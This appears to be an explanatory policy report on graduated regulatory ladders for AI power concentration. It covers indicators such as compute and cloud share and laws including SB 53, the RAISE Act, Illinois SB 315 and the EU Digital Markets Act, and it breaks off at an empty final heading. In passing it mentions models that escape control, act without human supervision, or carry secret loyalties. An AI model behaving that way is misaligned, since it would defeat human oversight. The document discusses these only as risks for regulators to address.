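# Graduated response ladders for AI power concentration: tiers, triggers and who acts

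## What a response ladder is and what it would measure

A graduated response ladder for AI power concentration is a set of public measures, ordered from mild to severe, that apply to a company as its power over artificial intelligence grows. The mildest are duties such as disclosure and outside audits. Stronger measures include mandatory reviews and duties to let rivals use a service on fair terms, and the most severe is the forced sale or separation of parts of the business. No government has enacted such a ladder for AI as a whole. The closest existing parallels are the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on the largest online platforms, and the extra capital that regulators require the largest global banks to hold.

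Each step of a ladder is a tier. An indicator is a measured quantity that stands in for power, such as a company's share of the world's AI computing capacity. A trigger is the condition that activates a tier, usually an indicator passing a threshold, for example when that share reaches 20%. The executor is the body that carries out the tier, such as a competition agency that sends in auditors.

Tiers differ in how much remains to be decided once a company has met the trigger. An automatic tier leaves nothing to decide, so every company above the threshold must, for example, file a yearly report on its computing capacity. A presumptive tier applies unless the company proves that it should not. A platform above the Digital Markets Act's size thresholds, for instance, can argue that it is not a gatekeeper. A discretionary tier applies only after an authority or court has examined the facts,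 as when a judge orders a company to sell a division at the end of a trial. Much of the dispute over ladders is about which kind to use where, because the choice determines who is harmed by delay and error. A company keeps its position while a discretionary case runs, but an automatic tier can be wrongly applied to it at once because of a bad measurement.

### The enforcement pyramid

The idea of answering companies in steps comes from regulation theory. Its best-known form is the enforcement pyramid, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992. Their example starts with persuasion, followed by a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the permanent loss of a licence. The width of each layer shows how often the regulator uses it, and persuasion, at the base, is the widest. In *Responsive regulation*, his summary of the theory, Braithwaite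 writes that regulators should normally use the lower measures until they fail. He argues that companies cooperate at the base because they can see that the regulator is able to escalate.

A regulator needs small penalties as well as a large one. If an agency's only power is to take a television station off the air, it cannot politically use that power except against an extraordinary offence, and the station knows this. Smaller penalties give the agency a believable response to smaller offences, and it can reserve the large one for a company that keeps refusing to comply.

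The idea rests partly on game theory. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner but both do badly if both cheat. The company wants to keep the cost of regulation down, and the regulator wants compliance. A tit-for-tat strategy does well in this game: the regulator cooperates first, punishes the company when it cheats, and cooperates again as soon as the company does. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite added that regulators may do best as "Benign Big Guns", which treat companies gently while holding a severe sanction and, crucially, a range of lesser ones. The early evidence was only suggestive. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, a cluster with enormous powers (to take over banks, or to stop production on oil rigs) hardly ever used them, but the data could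 not show whether these agencies achieved more than the others.

### Climbing without breaking a rule

Regulators move up the pyramid only when a company has failed to comply, which is conduct-based escalation. That makes the pyramid a poor fit for power concentration. A power ladder uses level-based escalation, in which measures get stronger as the company becomes more powerful, even if it has kept every rule. *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) warns in general terms against treating every form of regulatory escalation as an application of Ayres and Braithwaite's theory.

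Much of the pyramid's logic does not apply to a power ladder. A believable threat at the top of the pyramid discourages misconduct, but on a power ladder the same threat discourages growth, even when a company is growing because it has the better product. A company high on the pyramid can also move down quickly, because the regulator eases off once it starts complying. A company that owns 30% of the world's AI computing capacity can move down only by selling some of it or waiting for its rivals to build more.

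A level-based measure therefore cannot be justified as a penalty, since there is no offence. The justification has to be what this much power makes possible or likely. Marciniak (2026) gives one such justification in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of the effects on fundamental rights in the European Union. Marciniak grants that concentration violates nobody's rights by itself, and that large firms can speed up innovation and run reliable services, but says the danger is greatest when four conditions coincide: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and those affected have no effective way to get a decision reviewed.

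On this view, dependence justifies a response, and size is at most a symptom of it. This also seems to favour the lower tiers in many cases, because disclosure can deal with opacity and an appeals process can deal with the lack of review. Only the difficulty of replacing the provider calls for anything like access duties or breakup. The weak point is measurement, because replaceability is the only one of the four conditions that the usual metrics even roughly capture.

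Ayres and Braithwaite themselves defended a kind of level-based rule, separately from their argument for the pyramid. Under what they called partial-industry regulation, the government might cap the prices of the dominant firm alone and leave its smaller rivals free to undercut it. The firm's market power is enough to justify the cap, even if it has done nothing wrong. They favored leaving the smaller firms out partly because of capture, the tendency of regulators to end up serving the industry they oversee. A captured regulator can enforce a cartel if its rules bind every firm, but this is much harder when small firms can still cut prices. The argument applies fairly well to AI, and it gives a reason to exempt small developers that is separate from sparing them paperwork. But it concerns prices, and high prices are a minor part of what worries people about concentrated AI.

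One regime can use both kinds of escalation, basing a company's duties on how much power the company has and the response to a breach on how it has behaved.

### What "power" has to cover

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) defines power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power concentration is extreme when three conditions are all met: AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power (economic, political, military, or over what people know and believe), this severely disempowers a majority of people, and the situation becomes entrenched as "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

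Stead and Hobbs's acquisition category covers unequal access to the best models, unequal access to chips and data centres, and cases where an actor combines AI with another advantage, such as a government's security services. Disempowerment may happen through elections and courts, lost wages, force, or control of information. In their account of entrenchment, rulers and chief executives have always needed other people, such as generals, officials and senior staff, who could refuse or remove them. AI systems that do the same work loyally would take that check away. Ordinary people similarly lose leverage once neither the economy nor the army needs their labour.

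Market share measures some of the first component and very little of the other two. It shows when a company is gradually outselling its rivals. It would not show a laboratory's models suddenly pulling ahead through automated research, or somebody giving a widely used system a secret loyalty, because neither has to affect sales. Governments also have no market share, though several of Stead and Hobbs's routes involve them.

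Even within the economy, a company's share of a single market can be a misleading measure of its power. Marciniak gives the example of a market where several competing models all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Buyers see a choice of models, but the shared provider or supplier has the control. Marciniak would therefore look at the whole network of dependencies connecting chips, cloud contracts, developer tools, data and access to users.

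Timing is also a problem. If entrenchment means that nobody can reverse the situation, an indicator that detects it comes too late to be useful. A ladder therefore has to respond to signs of the first component, and nearly all the companies it acts on will be nowhere near the extreme scenario. How much this matters depends on how burdensome the lower tiers are and how likely one thinks the scenario is. Stead and Hobbs offer a framework for assessing that likelihood but don't estimate it.

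### The candidate indicators and their latest readings

The usual candidates for measuring AI power concentration are chips, cloud computing, revenue from models, numbers of users, and the dependence of public bodies. Some of these measures are much closer to ready for use than others.

Chips are the furthest along. Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By Epoch AI's count, Google owned the most, thanks to chips it designed itself.

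Stead and Hobbs give a different figure, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, because it would leave only about four percentage points for Meta and Oracle together, and Meta is one of the four largest owners. Two-thirds is almost exactly the same three companies' share of spending on cloud services, so someone may have confused the two measures. A trigger based on the wrong measure would apply to different companies.

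The dataset behind the ownership shares is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and its method matters for anyone who would hang a legal duty on it. It converts every chip into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the H100:

capacity = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

One of Google's TPUv7 chips performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI takes chip numbers from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, runs them through a simulation, and publishes the median, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile where it has one. A significant minority of the world's capacity falls under "other" owners, and smuggled chips are missing from the Chinese total. The estimates are perfectly good for research, but if they were used as a trigger, any company whose range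 included the threshold could dispute that it had crossed it. A real ladder would therefore probably have to compel companies to report their own holdings.

The dataset also tracks who owns computing capacity but not who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they run on. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A trigger based on ownership would miss two of the most important developers in the world and attribute the computing they use to the companies they rent it from. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Owners and users both seem to belong in a ladder, with different duties, because owners can cut off a developer's access and developers decide what their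 models will do.

These numbers go out of date quickly. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that pace, roughly half of the capacity that existed in the autumn of 2026 arrived after the count that produced the 71%. A threshold set as a share of the world total would hold up better than an absolute amount of computing, which would be outdated within a year or two, though someone would have to keep measuring the total. The newsletter also reports that 72% of global computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This bears on which governments could act as executor.

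The cloud computing figures originally come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of the $143 billion that businesses spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026). By the third quarter the market had reached $168 billion. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google's share rose three points over the year while Amazon's fell three. A swap like that would barely change the leaders' combined share, but if the trigger were set on each company's own share, Google would move closer to it and Amazon further away. Cloud spending also includes a great deal of ordinary storage and software unrelated to AI.

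Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time in that quarter. Anthropic rents most of its own computing but now also ranks among the large sellers of cloud services, a sign that the layers have blurred.

Model revenue and user numbers are hard to interpret until they are defined. The big cloud companies resell models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, so one sale can appear in two companies' accounts. A person who reads an AI summary above some search results has also used a model, perhaps without meaning to. Spending is a less ambiguous sign of a developer's scale. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. But spending does not show how many people would be stuck without the company.

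Public bodies' dependence on suppliers is closest to what Marciniak and Stead and Hobbs are worried about, but neither work quantifies it. One possible measure is the number of essential public services that would stop if a given supplier withdrew, with each service weighted by how many months a replacement would take. Governments would have to collect this data from their own departments, which have little reason to disclose that they are locked in.

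### The AI Power Disparity Index

A proposal from 2025, the AI Power Disparity Index, tries to get beyond market data altogether. It treats power as a relation between two actors, A and B, and follows the political scientist Robert Dahl in breaking that relation into parts. A has bases, the resources it can draw on, such as data or money. It has means, the ways it can use them on B. The scope is the set of B's actions that A can affect, and the degree is how much A can change the probability of each one. For an action s, the degree can be written as

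P(B does s, given A's attempt) − P(B does s, without it)

The proposal adds to these the cost to A of exerting influence and the cost to B of complying. Each pair of actors then has a profile of six entries, and the profiles together form a network. The proposal starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. The network therefore shows governments as holders of power alongside companies, which no market statistic does.

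The index cannot yet measure anything. The standard handbook for building composite indices has ten steps, and the proposal covers only the first, the theoretical framework. A panel of experts would choose the indicators, data sources and output by answering several rounds of questions anonymously until their views settle. Even then, some entries will be hard to measure. Degree depends on what B would have done otherwise, which nobody observes, and the designers concede that proxies such as a count of press releases capture influence over the political agenda only roughly.

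A ladder faces two further obstacles. The initial scheme treats the technology sector as a single actor, but a tier has to apply to a particular company. This looks fixable, because the designers allow for splitting the sector up later. The second obstacle is more fundamental. A trigger needs a number and a threshold. The designers regard a single figure for an actor's total power as futile, because bases, means and costs may share no common scale, and they set no target for how power ought to be distributed. Either somebody overrides the designers and chooses weights, which would be a political decision however technical it looked, or the ladder uses several separate triggers, in which case a company may be high on one and low on the rest.

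## The case for starting with disclosure, audits and review

Most measures of AI power are still outsiders' estimates, and some do not exist yet. On one view, governments therefore know too little about AI companies to justify anything drastic, so a ladder's lowest tiers should make the companies disclose what they know and let outsiders check it. Disclosure costs little, a legislature can repeal the requirement if it proves pointless, and the information improves every later decision, including a decision to go no further.

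*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. The report is mainly about the dangers of the most capable models, although it lists market concentration among the risks, and it endorses no particular bill. Most of its argument also applies to concentrated power.

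The argument starts from an "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific review of AI safety. A government that acts early, on little evidence, may adopt useless measures, but one that waits for better evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend policies that produce evidence. They want to fill a large gap. A 2024 index of 14 major developers gave them average transparency scores of 34% for training data, 31% for how they reduce risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. Better information could help officials buy AI systems, judge whether more rules are necessary, and decide where to send a limited number of inspectors.

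Information duties are cheap mainly for the companies. The report points out that companies already produce much of this information for themselves and can give the commercially sensitive parts to the government alone. But an agency without the staff to read the filings would gain little from them. According to the report, handling mandatory incident reports at the US cybersecurity agency will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though the expected benefits are far greater.

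The claim that disclosure is reversible is more convincing. A government can stop asking for reports, but putting a company back together after a breakup would be very hard. The exception is a trade secret, which can't be made secret again after it is published.

### The tiers already in law

Several laws now place duties of this kind on AI developers. The three American laws share the same trigger, while the two European laws each have their own.

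| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations to train a model; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; ownership statement | January 2027 |
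| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | August 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Risk assessment, risk reduction, audit, data access for researchers | January 2027 for ChatGPT |

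California's law has two automatic tiers. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. If its revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, also exceeds $500 million, it must publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and lets only the attorney general sue for it.

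New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of computing, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) bars a large developer from building or running a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The developers pay for the office, which may also consider further reporting requirements.

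Illinois was the first state to add an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to states regulating AI developers. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The audit report states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

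Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. This is a real but limited improvement, because the auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework could follow it and pass.

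The EU AI Act has a tier for general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this tier, but the developer can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also place a model there for other reasons, including its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Of all the triggers in these laws on models, this user threshold is the closest to a measure of dependence.

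### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and their content, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, about three and a half times the threshold.

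ChatGPT counts as a search engine under the DSA because it can search the web. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), OpenAI must therefore assess the risks its service poses to elections, public health, minors and the variety of news media, among other things, and take steps to reduce them. It must also submit to independent audits, publish an archive of the advertisements it carries, and give vetted researchers access to data.

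The designation may leave out much of what people do with ChatGPT. The 159.1 million figure counts users of the search function, and many conversations with the chatbot don't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare this to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. They think the chat function might still be covered because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", but the Commission has not yet accepted this argument.

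The designation also took a long time. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026), OpenAI announced in October 2025 that its user numbers were well above the threshold, and the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of 2026. The designation came about ten months after the announcement, and the duties start about four months after that. OpenAI had supplied the number itself, so the delay probably had more to do with deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is than with establishing how many users it had. A ladder whose tiers apply only to defined types of service would risk the same delay with each new product.

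### What the filings would show about power

Legislators wrote all these triggers for other harms. In the three state laws, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control. A company could take over nearly the whole market without any such incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which can itself concentrate power. The Digital Services Act measures reach, but in absolute numbers. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) counts 28 services in its top tier, so passing the threshold is weak evidence that a company dominates its market.

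Some of the data would still be useful to anyone tracking concentration, and ownership is the best covered. New York and Illinois require a large private developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the past five years. A cloud company with a large stake in a developer would be named. A listed developer only has to name owners of 50% or more, so the same stake would no longer have to be disclosed under these rules once the developer went public. US securities law separately requires disclosure of stakes above 5% in listed companies, which makes this gap less serious.

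The state laws require almost no disclosure about computing contracts. A developer has to know whether its training passed 10²⁶ operations, but it does not have to report how much computing it uses in total, who supplies that computing, how long the contracts run or whether the supplier can cut off access. A cloud company that trains no frontier model of its own files nothing, however many developers depend on it. This is a serious omission because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity.

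The filings also would not show how much the rest of society depends on a company. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that companies hosting models for others could publish regular reports on how those models are used across the economy. This would cover open models too, whose developers often cannot track who uses them. SB 53 does not require such reports, and none of the state laws requires a count of the public bodies that rely on each supplier.

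Two sources of information go beyond market data. The summaries of internal-use risks might warn officials early if a laboratory is pulling ahead through automated research. They are confidential and cover only catastrophic risk, so this depends on how much the companies choose to write. In Europe, researchers can use the Digital Services Act to study influence over information. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, and outsiders will now be able to study ChatGPT the same way.

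A disclosure tier for concentration would have to cover different information: the computing capacity a company owns and rents, its largest suppliers and customers, its stakes in other AI companies, and any exclusive or cut-off terms in its contracts. Both developers and owners of computing capacity would have to file. The audit would in some ways be easier than the one in Illinois, because the auditor would be checking quantities instead of safety processes. The auditor could also compare filings from both parties to a computing contract, and investigate if a developer reports renting far less from a cloud company than the cloud company reports supplying. The Illinois rules on independence and access could stay much as they are.

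### From audit to review

An audit examines what a company has already done and ends in a report. Under mandatory review, a company above the trigger would have to notify an authority of certain deals and wait for an answer before making them. Merger control already works this way for many acquisitions, though companies can sometimes structure a partnership to avoid it. A review tier for AI could cover all acquisitions of AI companies by the largest firms, whatever the price, along with exclusive partnerships and very large computing contracts.

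The reviewer could refuse an acquisition outright. For other deals, refusing a particular term would usually make more sense. A computing contract might be harmless except for a clause giving one customer first claim on all of a supplier's new capacity. In a partnership, the problem might be exclusivity, or a board seat that lets a cloud company see a rival developer's plans. The main advantage of this review is that a deal is much easier to stop than to undo. None of the state laws gives officials the power to refuse deals or terms. New York's filing requirement slightly resembles a licence, but the Act gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete statement, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day.

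Reviews take time, and delays matter in an industry growing as fast as AI. If the world's AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, it grows by about a quarter during a three-month review. A workable system would probably need a short deadline, after which a deal goes ahead unless the authority has objected.

A harder problem is that reviewing deals doesn't cover companies that grow by building. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to notify the authority of their large computing contracts. Google, which owns more AI computing capacity than anyone else, could add the same amount without giving notice by building data centres with its own chips. A review tier could therefore favour the company that controls the most layers of the supply chain. The authority could require notice of large construction projects too, but refusing them would amount to a cap on growth, which is too severe for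 a mild tier. A reasonable compromise might be to require notice of both deals and construction, but allow refusal only for acquisitions and for terms that restrict other companies.

### Training compute as a trigger

Most of the laws on models use training compute, the number of operations that went into making a model, but it is becoming a worse proxy for capability. Bommasani and colleagues describe how developers have improved models by using more computing when the model answers a question, which training compute doesn't count. Reaching a given level of performance also takes less computing than it used to. A very capable model can therefore stay below the threshold. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer near the frontier. At that rate, the largest runs go from the European threshold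 to the American one in about 20 months.

Training compute is still a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas test results only come later. The state laws also count the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which captures part of the shift. To keep the threshold from going out of date, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must aim for definitions that a company can apply in advance and that outsiders can verify.

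The simpler answer for a power ladder is to use a trigger other than training compute. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to choose a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule, and they give the number of commercial users as a possible sign of broad dependence. Training compute describes how a developer made a model, not who relies on it. Its declining usefulness as a threshold is a problem for the current safety laws, but a weak argument against starting with disclosure.

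### Whether disclosure leads anywhere

The more serious objection is that governments will stop at disclosure, audits and review. Some scholars call this "transparency washing", in which companies publish documents, officials point to them, and nothing else changes. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found something close to this pattern. Only 22% of the provisions they examined were in binding law, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample required model developers to evaluate their models. But the jurisdictions studied have no frontier developer of their own and have limited leverage over the leading companies, so the findings are weaker evidence about what the United States will do.

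The American record is mixed. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 describes an independent audit requirement that would have started in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The law as passed does not require audits. New York legislators also considered yearly third-party audits in 2025 but did not adopt them. The fines are also small. The maximum for a repeated violation in New York and Illinois is $3 million. Based on Josh You's estimate, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure roughly every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a fine can reach 6% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover.

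Supporters can point to Illinois, which passed its audit requirement only nine months after California settled for disclosure. The Illinois requirement also starts two years earlier than the one California dropped would have. Bommasani and colleagues also reply that governments should plan in advance how they will analyse the disclosures and base decisions on them. This seems right, but the state laws barely do it. Officials in all three states will write yearly reports and can recommend changes, but the legislature would then have to pass new legislation to make them.

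Progress so far has also been only in safety checks. No state has moved from disclosure to measuring concentration, let alone limiting it, and the companies with the most to lose could lobby against a second law. If disclosure is to be the first tier of a response to power concentration, the same law probably has to set the numerical threshold for the next tier.

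## The case for presumptions from numbers: the EU Digital Markets Act

Officials can learn how large a company is from disclosure, but disclosure doesn't settle what they may do about it. A second view is that the figures should have legal force and trigger presumptive tiers. A company above a published threshold would be presumed to have power unless it proved otherwise, and nobody would first have to show that it had harmed anyone. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, already works this way for large online platforms.

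The main argument for this approach is that competition cases take too long. An authority usually has to define a market, show that the company dominates it and prove that a particular practice is abusive, while the company holds most of the evidence. The European Commission opened its case about Google's treatment of rival shopping services in November 2010 and decided it in June 2017. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in September 2024. By then, many of the rivals the case was meant to protect had lost their chance to compete. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), which covers the DMA's first two years of full operation, argues that working case by case would have cost more and taken much longer. The Commission enforces the Act, so it is not a neutral judge of it, but the Google case supports its claim about speed.

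Supporters also think it is fair to put the burden of proof on the company, because it knows its own users far better than any official does. They think a mistaken presumption does less harm than a delay. A company wrongly caught by a threshold pays for some unnecessary compliance work, but a market that closes to competitors while officials gather evidence may never reopen. These arguments depend on the numbers tracking power well enough for the presumption to be right most of the time.

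### From threshold to designation

The Act covers ten types of "core platform service", including search engines, social networks, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. A company that provides one of them is a gatekeeper if it meets three criteria in Article 3. Each criterion has a numerical test, and a company that passes the test is presumed to meet the criterion.

| Criterion | Numerical test |
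|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway between businesses and end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

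None of these thresholds is a market share, so nobody has to define a market, which the two sides in a competition case often argue about for years. The gateway test requires both kinds of user because the Act is aimed at companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The three-year test filters out services that are only briefly popular, but it also lets a new service grow for three years before the presumption applies. At the current pace, the world's AI computing capacity would grow sixteenfold in that time.

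The company counts its own users, following rules in an annex to the Act. For example, it must count each person only once a month, however often they visit, and it cannot split one service into several because the web address differs by country. It must notify the Commission within two months of meeting all the thresholds. Self-reporting avoids one of the problems with using outside estimates of chip ownership as a trigger, since a company can't easily dispute a figure it supplied. If the company fails to notify, the Commission can still designate it using whatever information is available, and can fine it up to 1% of its worldwide turnover.

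After receiving complete information, the Commission has 45 working days to designate the company as a gatekeeper. The company then has six months to comply with the duties. The process takes about ten months from the day the company passes the thresholds, and the first round kept to this timetable. The Act began to apply in May 2023, the Commission designated the first six gatekeepers that September, and their duties started in March 2024.

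The Act allows for errors in both directions. A company above the thresholds can argue that, exceptionally, it does not meet the criteria. If its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, the Commission can open an investigation, which it should try to finish within five months. The Commission can reject weaker arguments within the original 45 working days. It can also designate a company below the thresholds after investigating for about a year and weighing factors such as network effects, switching costs and control of several layers of the supply chain. The Act combines a presumptive tier with a discretionary one that leads to the same duties.

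### What a gatekeeper has to do

A gatekeeper may not combine people's personal data across its services without their consent, stop businesses from offering lower prices elsewhere, or use the private data of its business users to compete with them. It may not rank its own products above similar ones from rivals. It must let people remove most apps, change default settings and take their data to another service. The owner of an operating system must allow rival app stores. Messaging services must connect with rivals that ask, in stages, from texts between two people at first to group video calls four years after designation.

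The package also includes some of the milder measures that advocates of disclosure want. Gatekeepers must publish a summary of how they comply, submit an audited description of how they profile consumers, and tell the Commission about every planned acquisition in the digital sector, however small. The Act does not let the Commission block these deals, but national authorities can use the information to request a merger review. Gatekeepers do not have to report an exclusive partnership or a large computing contract unless it gives one company control over the other.

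Almost all of these duties apply at once. A company has the same duties for a service with 46 million users as for one of the same type with 400 million. The DMA therefore responds to growing power in one large step, rather than the several steps of a graduated ladder.

Article 17 provides one lower step, for a company that is not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. The Commission may apply only duties from a shorter list, such as data portability and interoperability, and only those needed to stop the company from becoming entrenched by unfair means. This may be the Act's most useful provision for anyone worried about AI, because other measures come too late once a company is entrenched. But no number triggers it, so the Commission has to investigate and make a forecast. It would then have to defend that forecast in court against a company that may have emerged only two or three years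 earlier.

### Escalation after a breach

Once a company is a gatekeeper, further escalation depends on its conduct. The Commission can first specify how the company must carry out many of its duties. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to stop and may fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum rises to 20% if the company commits a similar breach involving the same service within eight years. The Commission can also charge the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it delays obeying an order.

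The most severe measures are in Article 18. Three non-compliance decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years, about any of its services, count as systematic non-compliance. The Commission then investigates for up to 12 months, or 18 with extensions. If it also finds that the company has maintained, strengthened or extended its position as a gatekeeper, it can impose any behavioural or structural remedy that is necessary and proportionate. It can also temporarily ban the company from making acquisitions in the affected services.

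A company that obeys every rule will therefore never face a breakup under the DMA, however powerful it becomes. This will suit people who think only an offence can justify a forced sale, but it leaves out the case that matters most to people who worry about power itself, where a company lawfully wins nearly the whole market.

Article 18 would also take years to reach. The Commission took 13 months to reach each of its first two non-compliance decisions. Three cases of that length in a row, followed by a 12-month investigation, would take more than four years. The Commission can run cases in parallel, but by April 2026 no company had more than one decision against it.

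### Rebuttals and the ByteDance case

The strength of the presumption depends on how easily companies can rebut it. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not important gateways, although they had passed the thresholds. In 2024 it accepted similar arguments for Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's Bing and Edge, the social network X, and the advertising services of Microsoft, X and TikTok.

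That makes ten services, against 23 under designation in April 2026, so the thresholds alone would have caught quite a few services that the Commission did not think were gateways. Bing, for example, had more than 45 million users in the EU but handled only a small fraction of the searches that Google did, and a threshold in absolute numbers does not measure that difference. The Commission can consider market position at the rebuttal stage, but only after the company has raised it. If the rebuttal leads to an investigation, the company has no duties for that service until the Commission decides, so in these cases the delay still favours the company.

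ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had less success. It met the first criterion because of its worldwide market value, but argued that this value came mainly from its business in China and that its EU turnover was low. It also argued that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Google, which had copied its short videos, and that many TikTok users also used other platforms. The Commission rejected these arguments without opening an investigation, and ByteDance sued in November 2023.

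The General Court, which hears challenges to the Commission's decisions, dismissed *ByteDance v Commission* in July 2024. It held that a company's arguments must show with a high degree of plausibility that the presumption is in doubt. This standard is demanding because the company must meet it in its first submission. The court accepted that ByteDance's high worldwide value and large number of European users reflected its financial strength and its potential to make money from those users. It did not accept that TikTok was still a challenger, because TikTok had quickly reached about half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU and young people were especially heavy users. The judges found some mistakes in the Commission's reasoning, but none that would have changed the result. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which considers only points of law.

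The General Court took eight months to rule, which is fast for a case of this kind. Its president had refused to suspend the designation, so TikTok had to comply from March 2024 while its owner was still in court.

The ruling on market value also matters for AI because investors value the leading developers at many times €75 billion, based largely on expected future earnings. After *ByteDance*, such a company could not easily avoid the first criterion by pointing to its small European sales.

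### Two years of enforcement

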